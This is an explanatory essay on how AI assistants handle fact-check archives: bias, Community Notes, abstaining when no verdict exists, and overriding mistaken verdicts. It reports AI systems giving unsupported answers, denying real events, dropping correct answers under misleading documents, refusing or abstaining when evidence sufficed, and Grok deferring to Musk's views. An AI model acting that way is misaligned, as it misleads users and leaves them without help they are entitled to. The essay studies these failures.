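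A model given an archive depends on it more visibly. With PolitiFact summaries in its prompt, GPT-4o Search linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 59% of its answers, up from 46%. Concern about relying on a few organizations is older than chatbots. Poynter (2018) reported that the political news site RealClearPolitics had started reviewing the work of six American fact-checkers, partly because technology companies were treating them as arbiters of truth.

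A developer who wants archives with different political leanings may have few to choose from. Ryan noted in June 2026 that *The Dispatch*, a conservative site, had updated its fact-check section only once since the previous October. Its editor said the site had published fact-checks without labeling them that way, and that he hoped to restart the section. The choice can be even narrower outside English. Stewart and colleagues found 24 languages that are each the main publishing language of only one certified fact-checking organization. An assistant that answers from local fact-checks in one of those languages takes on that organization's choices and has no local alternative to compare them with.

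### Does fresh judgment avoid the problem?

An assistant that judges claims for itself can examine claims from both parties that fact-checkers haven't checked. But its own judgment may be biased too. DeVerna and colleagues cite several studies that measured political bias in language models. Models also learn from fact-checks, so an assistant can inherit an archive's slant even when it judges a claim for itself.

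Users are less able to notice an archive's bias when the assistant presents the archive's verdict as its own. Someone who distrusts PolitiFact can discount an answer that begins "PolitiFact rated this False". If the assistant gives the same conclusion without attribution, they can't tell how much of it came from PolitiFact.

One advantage of fresh judgment is that developers can test it much more thoroughly. A developer can easily have a model rate thousands of statements twice, once for each party, which nobody can ask PolitiFact's editors to do. For example, the developer can change "Republican senator" to "Democratic senator" in a claim about a tax bill and leave the evidence alone. If the verdicts change more often in one party's favor, the model is biased. The same method can test an assistant that defers, whose filter might accept a doubtful match more readily when the verdict embarrasses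 one side.

### Several archives, or a crowd

Showing verdicts from several archives side by side would let users see where fact-checkers disagree, but most claims don't have several verdicts. Markowitz and colleagues took 100 statements that PolitiFact had checked and looked for them elsewhere. FactCheck.org had covered 21 of them, and Snopes had covered eight of those 21. An assistant with all three archives would therefore have only PolitiFact's verdict on the other 79. Where the archives overlapped, the researchers found no disagreement about whether a statement was true or false.

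Community Notes deals with bias differently. X shows a note to the public only if enough contributors rate it helpful, including people who have usually disagreed with each other in the past. The software that applies this rule is called a *bridging algorithm*. Neither political camp can publish a note by itself, whereas the larger camp could under a simple majority vote. Meta adopted a similar system for its American platforms when it dropped fact-checkers.

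However, notes are not fully independent of fact-checkers. Stewart and colleagues examined 671,358 notes in 79 languages, written between September 2024 and June 2025, and found that 3.2% linked to an organization certified by the International Fact-Checking Network. Borenstein and colleagues found a higher share, at 5% or more of English notes and 7% of those rated helpful. They counted any link that contained a phrase like "fact-check" and left out notes saying a post was not misleading.

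Stewart and colleagues call volunteers' reliance on fact-checkers minimal, while Borenstein and colleagues say that high-quality notes can't be produced without professional fact-checking. The second claim goes too far, since about 93% of helpful English notes cited no fact-checker. But a volunteer can read a fact-check and link only to the documents behind it, so counting links probably understates the reliance. Volunteers also use fact-checks where they are hardest to replace, since notes on posts tied to a wider narrative or conspiracy theory were about twice as likely to cite one.

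Bridging also provides a test of Zuckerberg's charge, because notes that cited fact-checkers should rarely win approval from both sides if most people on one side regarded fact-checkers as hopelessly biased. Of these notes, 12.7% were rated helpful, compared with 8.1% of the others. But fact-checks may exist more often for claims that are easy to refute, which would raise the success rate even if readers didn't trust the fact-checkers. The results also varied by language, with Japanese notes that cited fact-checkers succeeding more than twice as often as Japanese notes overall, and Italian ones doing slightly worse than average.

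Borenstein and colleagues found that raters were more likely to praise the sources in notes with fact-checking links, but also more likely to complain that sources were missing or unreliable.

A bridging algorithm, which requires agreement across political lines, can suppress a correct note because one side dislikes it. Stewart and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation never got enough agreement to appear. The algorithm also can't correct a bias in what volunteers choose to write about. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) adds that volunteers lack professional training, accountability and a common method, and recommends notes as a complement to fact-checkers.

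An assistant could use notes as a second opinion on a fact-check. A helpful note that cites the original vote record or court ruling would add some independent support. If the note only links back to the same PolitiFact article, the assistant still has one verdict, though it has also learned that people with different politics found the note helpful.

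## What should an assistant say when the archive is silent?

An assistant can search several archives and Community Notes and still find no verdict on the user's claim. Suppose someone asks whether Ashbury, the invented town from the claim-matching examples, closed two libraries in 2026. The nearest entry in the archive is "Ashbury closed all its libraries in 2024", with the verdict "False". The town closed only one library in 2026, but no fact-checker has written about it.

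The assistant has four options:

| Option | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| Report the missing verdict | "I didn't find a fact-check of this claim. The closest one is about 2024, so it doesn't answer your question." |
| Abstain | "I didn't find a fact-check, and I can't tell whether the claim is true. The council's list of open branches should settle it." |
| Give a labeled fresh judgment | "I didn't find a fact-check, so this is my own conclusion. The claim looks false, because the council's minutes record one closure this year." |
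| Stretch the nearest verdict | "False. Fact-checkers have already debunked this." |

The first answer describes only the archive, and the next two add what the assistant itself knows. The assistant should offer a fresh judgment only if its confidence exceeds the abstention threshold. It has to label that judgment as its own, because someone using a fact-checking tool would otherwise assume that a fact-checker had reached it.

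The stretched verdict happens to be right, since Ashbury didn't close two libraries, but the assistant would have given the same answer if the libraries had closed. The user may now tell her neighbors that fact-checkers looked into this year's closures, though they didn't. She will also trust the answer too much, since a verdict borrowed from another claim is right only about half the time.

### Why "no verdict" doesn't mean "no evidence"

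"There is no evidence that Ashbury closed two libraries" is a claim about the world, though it may sound like a cautious way to report a missing fact-check. It implies that somebody looked for evidence, but the assistant only searched a collection of articles, and the council's minutes could contain enough evidence to settle the question. Many users would probably hear "no evidence" as a polite "false". "Unproven" is no better, because Snopes uses that word as a rating.

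Saying "Fact-checkers haven't debunked this" misleads in the other direction. It would be true even of a rumor that started an hour ago, but it suggests that fact-checkers examined the claim and found nothing wrong.

Even "no fact-check exists" is too strong, since the search may have missed one. CLAIMGATE, which Forcha and colleagues built to check spoken claims against statutes and medical guidance, had this problem. Its answer "not covered" means that the rules it found don't settle the claim, not that the claim is false. In a test on 141 claims about traffic law, it gave this answer 39 times. The answer was correct for 16 claims, the only ones in the test that no rule covered. For the other 23, the collection contained a rule that settled the claim, and in 13 of those cases the search missed it. An assistant that turned "not covered" into "no law covers this" would therefore have been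 wrong 23 times out of 39, while "I didn't find a rule that settles this" would have been accurate every time.

The worst thing an assistant can say is that the user is mistaken. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC, 22 public broadcasters asked four assistants questions about the news. One question was why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Two astronauts had recently spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Google's Gemini replied in Finnish that no astronauts had been stuck and suggested the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. It gave a very similar reply in Portuguese, with no sources. We can't tell whether Gemini searched and found nothing or never searched, but "I didn't find any reports of this" would have done much less harm in either case.

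### How often models answer anyway

The PolitiFact experiment also tested whether models would abstain when a search of the archive found nothing useful. DeVerna and colleagues told the models to answer "Not enough information" if the fact-checks in the prompt weren't relevant to the claim. They counted abstaining as correct for the about 3% of claims where the search failed to return the right summary, and as a mistake for all the others.

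The models' high accuracy on this test means very little. Out of 1,000 claims, about 30 would come without the right summary, so a model that never abstained would be 97% accurate and would miss all 30. Precision, the share of abstentions that were justified, and recall, the share of the 30 that the model caught, are more informative, and both were low for every model. The models abstained on about 100 claims in 1,000. Even if those had included all 30, the other 70 would have been claims whose rating was in the prompt. In practice, the models also gave ratings for many of the 30.

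The test is a little unfair to the models, because another summary in the prompt might have covered the same rumor. The models also showed some sign of detecting failed searches, since they abstained nearly twice as often on Pants on Fire claims, for which the search was considerably less reliable.

Joren and colleagues studied the problem with more cases in *Sufficient Context* (2024). They checked whether the documents a search returned were enough to infer the answer, and sorted the models' responses into correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations. Large models tended to answer even when the documents were insufficient. Small models sometimes abstained or made mistakes even when the documents were sufficient. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026), the models tested answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions for which they had insufficient passages, and refused up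 to 29.7% of those for which they had enough.

The same paper cites a result in which a model's wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no documents to 66.1% with insufficient ones. Perhaps a page of related text makes a guess look well founded.

Some models do the opposite. In tests of *MuninAI* (2026), a system for research groups, two Qwen models from Alibaba received five research abstracts with each question. When the right abstract was missing, they tended to treat the five as all the information available and declined to answer. One abstained on 75% of questions with the abstracts and 23% without them, and the other on 50% and 4%. Without the abstracts, the models had answered some of these questions correctly from memory. A fact-checking assistant that finds no verdict should say so, but it could still offer what it knows, labeled as its own answer.

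### Why a near miss is harder than an empty search

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models instructed to abstain when the evidence was missing or misleading. The researchers created misleading evidence by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. The instructions worked when the evidence was missing but failed when it was misleading. The altered passage looked like a good source, so a model that didn't already know the answer had little chance of noticing the change.

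A false match should be easier to detect because the mismatch is in the text. The Ashbury article gives the year 2024, and the user asked about 2026. But models overlook such differences too. When Forcha and colleagues sent their verifier the line "license and registration please", which makes no claim, it found a statute about vehicle registration and marked the line as supported.

A larger collection makes near misses more common. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise*, Pavlíček and colleagues had a small Qwen model check 65 claims that annotators had labeled "not enough information". With small collections of about 50 passages, the system correctly abstained on 49 of them. With all of Wikipedia, it abstained on only 14, and nearly all of its mistakes were firm verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". For 39 of the claims, the small collections contained nothing about the subject, so the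 model had little to mistake for evidence. Wikipedia had pages on those subjects. A few of these pages may have settled claims that the annotators left open, but probably not enough to explain the drop from 49 to 14. An archive with hundreds of thousands of fact-checks is much more like Wikipedia than the small collections because it will nearly always contain something on the user's topic.

*Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) attributes models' unsupported answers to their training. Developers who train a model only on questions it should answer never penalize it for answering one it shouldn't. The researchers instead trained a model on matched versions of each question, with supporting evidence, conflicting evidence or none. It learned to abstain when the search had failed, with no measurable loss of accuracy on supported questions. It learned this only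 for failed searches, though. An assistant searching a large archive usually gets partly relevant evidence, and handling that remains an open problem.

### Abstaining with the answer in hand

An assistant can also claim to have too little information when it has enough. Pavlíček and colleagues looked for this error in their main test with the small collections, which covered 293 claims. The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted. For 33 of them, the model had received evidence that the annotators considered complete.

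The model itself abstained in 15 of these cases, usually because it required an explicit statement where the annotators had accepted an inference. For example, it did not treat evidence that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is science fiction as refuting a claim that it is a horror film. In four other cases, the evidence showed that a story came from a satirical or fabricated news site, and the model abstained on the grounds that this didn't establish whether the event had happened. Its standard of proof was stricter than the annotators', but it isn't obviously wrong, since a film can be both horror and science fiction.

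In the other 18 cases, the model reached a different verdict and the program overruled it. Pavlíček and colleagues had written *validation rules* that replaced a verdict with "not enough information" if the model's reply didn't support it properly. One rule required at least one passage that the model had marked as agreeing with its verdict. Another looked for words that report speech, such as "said" or "declared", and had the model check separately who had said what. The second rule caused eight of the 18 abstentions. The claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" in Nigeria triggered it because the program treated "states" as a verb.

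The rules did catch real errors. In five of the 18 cases, the model reasoned correctly that a claim was false but then wrote "supported" as its verdict. The program detected the contradiction but could only abstain. A developer could fix this by asking the model for its verdict again.

Larger models didn't solve the problem. When ten models from eight families read identical evidence, they answered "not enough information" on 8% to 38% of the claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The smallest model had the lowest rate. Nobody checked whether the evidence was complete, so some of these abstentions may have been justified.

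### Which error costs more

A developer can usually reduce one of these errors only by accepting more of the other. CLAIMGATE shows this trade-off clearly because Forcha and colleagues tested it with five rules in the prompt, with ten, and with none. The counts below come from the rates they published. A wrong verdict here is either a serious error or any verdict on a claim that no rule covered. The scores use the earlier scale, on which a right verdict scores 1, a wrong one scores −*c*, and "not covered" scores 0.

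| Version | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | "Not covered" | Score if *c* = 1 | Score if *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 97 | 5 | 39 | 92 | 77 |
| Ten rules | 105 | 11 | 25 | 94 | 61 |
| No rules | 72 | 24 | 45 | 48 | −24 |

The version with ten rules is more accurate, but it is the better choice only if a wrong verdict does less than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right one does good. A driver who is wrongly told that the police may not search his car could get into a lot more trouble than one who is told nothing, so Forcha and colleagues had good reason to prefer the version with five rules.

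The model without rules abstained more often than the others and still gave the most wrong verdicts, because it was poor at recognizing which claims it would get wrong.

The validation rules in Pavlíček and colleagues' system also look better when errors are penalized. The rules removed ten right verdicts and nine wrong verdicts of "supported" or "refuted", and the number of correct answers fell overall from 220 to 215. At *c* = 4, however, removing the ten right verdicts loses 10 points, while removing the nine wrong ones avoids a penalty of 36. The rule about reported speech contributed least to this gain, since it removed seven right verdicts and only three wrong ones.

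The balance also depends on how many of the users' claims the archive covers. Suppose an assistant abstains on 20% of the claims that have a verdict, and stretches a verdict to 10% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 questions, it would make these mistakes:

| Share of claims with a verdict | Verdicts it fails to give | Verdicts it stretches |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, as in the PolitiFact experiment | 194 | 3 |
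| 15% | 30 | 85 |

A developer who tested this assistant only on claims from the archive would conclude that it was far too timid and encourage it to answer more. But most claims that real users ask about have no verdict in the archive, so the assistant would then stretch existing verdicts to fit them even more often. The test set should therefore include claims without a verdict, in roughly the proportion that users ask about them.

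### When the archive answers part of the question

An archive may cover only some parts of a question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested models on such questions. A good answer uses the material for the parts it covers and states plainly which part it doesn't cover. Models told to stay within the material seldom invented the missing part. The main remaining failure was to answer the covered parts correctly but add an unsupported claim.

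Suppose the user asks how many libraries Ashbury closed in 2024 and how many in 2026. The fact-check gives the 2024 number but no reason for the closures.

- **Good:** "It closed three of its nine libraries in 2024, according to this fact-check. I didn't find anything about 2026."
- **Bad:** "It closed three of its nine libraries in 2024 because of budget cuts, according to this fact-check. I didn't find anything about 2026."

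The bad answer admits its gap about 2026, which makes the rest look more trustworthy. A reader can't tell that the budget cuts came from the model rather than the archive. An assistant that has admitted one gap still needs to check every other statement against its source.

Evidence can also narrow an answer without settling it. *CLADE* (2026) points out that earlier work, including *Sufficient Context*, classed this kind of evidence as simply insufficient. The Ashbury fact-check doesn't give the number of libraries that closed in 2026, but it shows that six of the nine remained after 2024. If asked about a rumor that seven closed in 2026, the assistant could reply that this is very unlikely unless the town had opened a new one. It should present this as its own inference, because the fact-checkers never considered the rumor.

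### What deployed assistants do

General-purpose models almost never decline to answer when they lack the information. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on questions about British public services, including benefits, taxes and immigration. They used a language model to write 22,066 questions and answers from 2,781 pages of GOV.UK, the British government's website. The 11 models had to answer from memory, without search.

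The models abstained on 0% to 1.37% of the questions. The program that detected abstentions mistook about 0.67% of ordinary answers for abstentions, so only one model, Kimi-K2-Instruct, had a rate clearly above the margin of error. Most answers agreed well with the official guidance, but each model also gave some very poor ones and rarely warned the user about them. Since GOV.UK has the answer to every question, the test measures whether models recognize gaps in their own memory. It doesn't show what they would do after searching the guidance and finding nothing.

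The Open Data Institute, where several of the researchers work, concludes that "no advice is better than bad advice" for questions like these. This is true when a wrong answer about visa rules leads someone to overstay. But someone who gets no answer about a benefit may miss the deadline to claim it. When an assistant can't help, it should at least name the office that can answer the question.

GOV.UK Chat, the government's assistant, answers only from published guidance and declines questions outside it. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions in two pilots. Some got no answer, even though the guidance covered the subject, because the assistant couldn't confidently interpret their wording. The developers therefore had it ask a clarifying question when the original was ambiguous. Asking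 is often better than any of the four options in the Ashbury example, where "Do you mean this year or 2024?" might have turned an apparent gap in the archive into a match.

The assistant now answers 88% of the questions within its scope, and 90% of its answers are accurate. So out of 100 such questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, nine an inaccurate one and 12 none. Many of the inaccurate answers are incomplete rather than false. Some users also wanted an adviser who could see their personal records, and published guidance cannot replace one. The Government Digital Service plans to pass these users to staff in the relevant department.

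The assistants in the broadcasters' study refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC test. Yet journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers they reviewed, and a significant accuracy problem in 20%. The prompts asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's reporting where possible, and some apparently used whatever they could find. Copilot used a BBC article from 2006 to answer a question about bird flu, and said that a vaccine trial was underway in Oxford. The study tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity from mid-2025, so current assistants may do better.

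More refusals wouldn't have fixed most of these answers. The BBC/EBU toolkit accompanying the study lists refusing a legitimate news question as a fault, along with an overconfident tone. Nearly half of the answers about the death toll of the 2025 Myanmar earthquake had significant problems, even leaving aside sourcing. An assistant can answer such a question well by giving the latest official count, its date and a warning that the number may still rise. But one BBC journalist, reviewing a different answer, complained that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation when it should have said "we don't know".

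## What should an assistant say when the archive seems wrong?

Sometimes an archive has a verdict on the exact claim a user asks about, but the assistant has good reason to think the verdict is wrong. The assistant can still honestly *report* the verdict by saying "PolitiFact rated this False in 2014," which is accurate even if PolitiFact made a mistake. Saying "This is false" would *assert* the verdict, because it is a statement about the claim itself rather than about PolitiFact.

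| What the assistant says | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| "PolitiFact rated this False in 2014" | PolitiFact published that rating |
| "PolitiFact rated this False in 2014, and I found nothing newer" | PolitiFact published that rating, and the assistant searched and found nothing |
| "PolitiFact showed in 2014 that this is false" | PolitiFact published that rating, and the claim is false |
| "This is false" | The claim is false |

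An assistant that doubts a verdict should report it with "rated" or "concluded". "Showed" and "debunked" imply that the claim is false, so using them asserts the verdict instead of only reporting it.

An assistant can report a verdict accurately and still mislead the user. Suppose someone asks whether Oregon is the most trade-dependent state, and the assistant replies only with PolitiFact's rating. She will reasonably take the rating as the assistant's own answer. If the assistant has also found newer figures that contradict the rating and doesn't mention them, she ends up with a false belief.

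### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both treat it as dishonest for an assistant to report a verdict while hiding strong evidence against it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It asks Claude to hold beliefs only as strongly as the evidence supports, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also says Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and shouldn't give vague answers to avoid controversy. Its ban on deception includes misleading people with technically true statements or selective emphasis, so Claude would probably break it by hiding such evidence.

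Anthropic lets Claude answer within a framework when the context makes the framework clear. If a user asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain the card without discussing whether tarot works. Similarly, if a user asks "How did PolitiFact rate this?", the rating is a complete answer. But a user who asks "Is this true?" isn't asking within PolitiFact's framework, because people consult fact-checkers to find out what is true.

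In the October 27, 2025 version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and to emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. By default, they should not lie, which included deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. PolitiFact's archive is presumably a reliable source, but so is a table of official trade statistics, so the instruction to use reliable sources doesn't settle a conflict between them.

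OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then, most recently on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the company's guidance around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to an earlier one in philosophy and practice. He quotes a new warning against a model "substituting its own judgment" for a person's. The warning is about what the person really wants, so it doesn't forbid a model from disagreeing with a fact-check.

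xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its chatbot Grok more pointed instructions about the press. An update in about May 2025 warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. Fortune (2025) reported on July 8 that new instructions told it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". They also told it not to avoid politically incorrect views if it could substantiate them.

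Anthropic's wording lets Claude depart from an official position when the evidence supports it. xAI told Grok to presume that a whole class of sources was biased before reading any of them. Taken literally, the instruction applied only to viewpoints, not to factual reporting. But a rating such as Half True involves both facts and judgment, so Grok could easily have read the instruction as a reason to discount such ratings.

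### What happened when xAI changed the wording

The effects of xAI's changes are unusually well documented. After the early July update, Fortune noticed an apparent shift to the right in Grok's answers, including a reference to "needed reforms like Project 2025", a conservative plan for the federal government. That month, Grok also praised Adolf Hitler and made antisemitic remarks. xAI apologized and temporarily withdrew the instructions, according to a summary of a *New York Times* investigation by the AI news site The Decoder.

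On July 8, Grok said that the number of genders was "potentially infinite". On July 11, xAI told Grok to be more independent and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media." Grok then called the idea "subjective fluff" and said that science recognized only two genders. On July 15, xAI restored an earlier set of instructions.

These are selected answers, and some of the difference could be chance. xAI also changed several instructions at once, so nobody can say how much of the shift came from the lines about the media. Still, the changes could well have caused the shift, since new instructions take effect immediately, without retraining. A user who asked on July 8 and again on July 11 would have received no warning that the instructions had changed.

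Grok also didn't become independent when xAI told it to distrust the press. xAI instructed the next version, Grok 4, to seek a "distribution of sources representing all parties and stakeholders" on contentious topics. The Decoder reported in another article that Grok 4 still searched for Musk's opinions on subjects such as abortion and immigration. In an explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, xAI said that when a user asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked up what xAI or Musk had said in order to match the company. xAI added a line telling Grok to base its responses on its own analysis.

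Published rules show users how a company wants its models to behave, but the models may behave differently. Anthropic acknowledges on the web page for *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behavior might not always match the document.

### When a document contradicts the model's own answer

A model that has the right answer often gives it up when it reads a document with a wrong one. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six language models on more than 1,200 questions about subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, first without a document and then with one. Some of the documents contained a version of the correct answer that had been altered by a little or a lot. The models gave up correct answers for the altered ones more than 60% of the time. They rarely kept a wrong answer when the document had the right one.

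The models were less likely to accept an altered answer when it was far from the truth, and when they had been more confident at the start. This makes errors in a carefully edited fact-check hard for them to catch, because those errors are usually plausible. A model would probably catch a verdict that put Oregon's exports at a thousand times their real value, but would probably miss one that used last year's figure.

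Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the goal *situated faithfulness*, which means trusting a document only as far as it deserves compared with what the model already knows. They tried having the model reason about whether to believe the document or itself, and having a program extract the model's confidence as a number and apply a fixed rule. GPT-4o did better with reasoning, while Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, did better with the rule. A developer who wants an assistant to question its archive should therefore test both methods on the model it uses.

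Real search results cause similar losses. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SealQA*, collected 254 questions for which a web search returns conflicting, misleading or unhelpful pages. These accuracy figures come from their tests:

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 16.9% | 60.2% |
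| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 37.8% | 63.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 answered 57 questions correctly by itself and only 28 after it read the search results, so it must have lost at least 29 correct answers. Its score also fell from 26 to 12 on the 79 questions whose answers never change, so changed facts can't explain all of the loss.

GPT-5 did much better with search, but Pham and colleagues had already published the questions and couldn't stop it from finding them online. They had also selected questions that earlier models failed to answer correctly, so none of these percentages describes ordinary use.

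Newer models can still give up correct answers after a poor search, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the test by Usmanova and colleagues. But most of the documents in that test were irrelevant rather than false. A false verdict that directly addresses the claim could be more persuasive than an irrelevant page, or it might be easier for a 2026 model to spot.

An assistant that reads the archive first seems much more likely to accept a wrong verdict than to reject a correct one. When DeVerna and colleagues supplied PolitiFact's ratings, GPT-4o Search seldom departed from them. A developer can reduce the risk of accepting a wrong verdict by having the model answer the question and record its confidence before it sees the archive, then compare its answer with the archive's verdict.

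### When to override a verdict

Noticing a disagreement is easier than knowing who is right. Suppose that a share *e* of an archive's verdicts are wrong, and that the assistant objects to a share *d* of the wrong verdicts and a share *f* of the right ones. The share of its objections that are justified is

*ed*/(*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*).

If 50 of an archive's 1,000 verdicts are wrong, and the assistant objects to 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, it will object to 30 wrong verdicts and 95 right ones. It will catch most of the archive's errors, but only 24% of its objections will be justified. For 80% to be justified, it would have to object to no more than about 0.8% of the right verdicts while still catching the same 30 errors.

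A good archive therefore deserves the benefit of the doubt, and an assistant should override a verdict only for reasons that rarely apply to correct ones. Some reasons are much better than others:

| Reason for doubt | Example | How the assistant could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Trade figures published after the rating | They may measure trade differently |
| Visible error | A percentage that doesn't follow from the article's own numbers | The numbers may contain a typo |
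| Primary source | The text of the law in question | The assistant may misread it |
| Memory | The model recalls a different answer | It may recall an outdated page or a rumor |

The first three give the user something to check. An assistant that relies on memory can offer only its own confidence, which may be badly calibrated. An assistant can also misread a primary source, as Forcha and colleagues' system did when it cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court had held.

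Users will also argue with the verdict. Someone who believes a rumor may call PolitiFact biased, repeat the claim more forcefully and accuse the assistant of spreading propaganda. None of this is evidence, because people who believe a false rumor insist on it about as much as people who believe a true one. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to change their stance solely to agree with the user. But if the user links to a court ruling issued after the fact-check, the assistant should read it and change its answer if the ruling warrants it. A developer can test whether the assistant gives in to pressure by asking the same question as a believer and as a skeptic, with no new evidence in either version, and checking that the verdict stays the same.

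The number of people who rely on an assistant also matters. If a million people judge a claim independently, each with an 80% chance of being right, about 800,000 will be right. If they all ask one assistant that is right 80% of the time, there is an 80% chance that they will all be right and a 20% chance that they will all be wrong. The average is the same, but in the bad case nobody has the right answer to share with the others. Anthropic raises a related concern, that Claude could have an outsized effect on society by nudging many people toward its own views. It still permits Claude to share those views and to say that some things are false.

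This argument for deference is weaker than it first seems, because an assistant that repeats a wrong verdict also misleads everyone who asks. But rival fact-checkers, politicians and readers can see PolitiFact's article and complain, as they did about the Half True ratings for Obama's health care promise, while hardly anyone can see what an assistant says in a million private conversations. An assistant that overrides a verdict should therefore say so and give its reason, so that the user can object, and its developer should send the suspected error to the fact-checkers. If they correct the article, people who use other assistants will benefit too.

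### How readers respond to AI fact-checks

The wording of an uncertain answer affects what people believe, and sometimes misleads them. In an earlier experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna and colleagues showed American participants true and false political headlines, some with fact-checks written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT labeled 90% of the false headlines as false but gave uncertain answers about many of the true ones.

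On average, ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks by humans did. Participants believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labeled them false. They also believed false headlines more when it labeled them uncertain, perhaps because they took the uncertainty as a sign that the headlines might be true.

Because ChatGPT was right about 90% of the false headlines, the finding about uncertainty comes from only a few of them. The model was also old, and a current one would make fewer mistakes. In a later experiment, *@Grok Is This True?* (2025), Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that chatbots' fact-checks moved beliefs toward the right answer about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats reacted to it differently,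 which didn't happen with Perplexity.

If vague doubt raises belief in false claims, an assistant that adds "but I'm not certain" to every verdict could do harm, because most of those verdicts would be correct. It would do better to express doubt only when it has a specific reason, and to state that reason. For example, it could say "PolitiFact rated this False, but it used 2013 figures and newer ones are out," so the user knows which part of the verdict to question. These experiments didn't test answers that present an archive's verdict alongside a conflicting one from the assistant, so we can only guess how readers would react to them.

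### A verdict with a mistake in it

Suppose a user asks whether library spending in Ashbury, the invented town from earlier examples, rose 25% in 2023. A fact-checker rated this claim False in March 2024. According to the article, spending rose from $4 million to $5 million, "an increase of 20%". But a $1 million increase on $4 million is 25%. The writer seems to have divided the increase by the new figure instead of the old one.

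The assistant shouldn't reverse the verdict yet, because the mistake could be in the printed figures instead of the percentage. If spending started at $4.17 million and someone rounded it, 20% would be right. Suppose 5% of the archive's verdicts are wrong, and a mismatch like this appears in 30% of wrong verdicts about percentages and 1% of correct ones. The odds that the verdict is wrong start at 1 to 19. The mismatch is 30 times as likely in a wrong verdict as in a correct one, so it raises those odds to 30 to 19, a probability of about 61%.

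The assistant shouldn't call the claim true, because it is only 61% confident and the threshold is 80% when a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good. It can still report the verdict and point out that the numbers don't match.

It then opens the town's accounts, which give spending of exactly $4 million and $5 million. Suppose it would find these figures 95% of the time if the verdict were wrong, and 2% of the time if the verdict were right. The odds rise by a factor of 47.5, to 75 to 1, or about 99%. This is probably too high, because the fact-checker may have adjusted for inflation or left out a building grant without saying so. If the assistant reads the article again and finds no sign of either, it might reasonably settle on 95% and answer:

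> "A fact-check from March 2024 rated this False, but I think the claim is true. The article says spending rose from $4 million to $5 million and calls that a 20% increase. It's 25%, and the town's accounts give the same two figures. I'm about 95% sure, but the fact-checker may have left out some spending without saying so."

The user learns what the fact-checker concluded and when, why the assistant disagrees, and how confident it is. She can redo the division herself in a few seconds. If the assistant had said only "True", she might later come across the fact-check and not know which answer to believe. If it had only repeated the fact-checker's "False", she would probably never find out about the mistake.

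If, however, the assistant only remembers reading that spending had risen a lot, it should report the verdict, search for the accounts, and leave out its recollection if it can't find them.

### What an archive-only assistant owes the user

Some assistants can't open the town's accounts. Operators, the organizations that run an assistant, may confine it to one archive, as Snopes did with FactBot. This is reasonable. A fact-checking organization has staff who research each verdict, and it wouldn't want a chatbot to contradict them publicly when three out of four of the chatbot's objections might be mistaken.

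The user still needs to know about the restriction. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI gave the example of a developer who tells the assistant to use only metric units. A user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The assistant should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometers. If it gives the kilometers without comment, OpenAI counts the answer as misleading. An archive-only assistant is in a similar position when someone asks whether a claim is true today. It could say:

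> "I can answer only from this archive. Its latest article on the subject is from September 2020 and rates the claim False. I can't check whether anything has changed since then."

OpenAI did make exceptions for instructions that a developer explicitly marked as confidential. The assistant could refuse to discuss them and, as a last resort, could even lie about them. An operator could therefore have hidden the restriction, but it would have little to gain, because a fact-checking tool depends on users' trust, and users who discovered the restriction themselves might stop believing its other answers.

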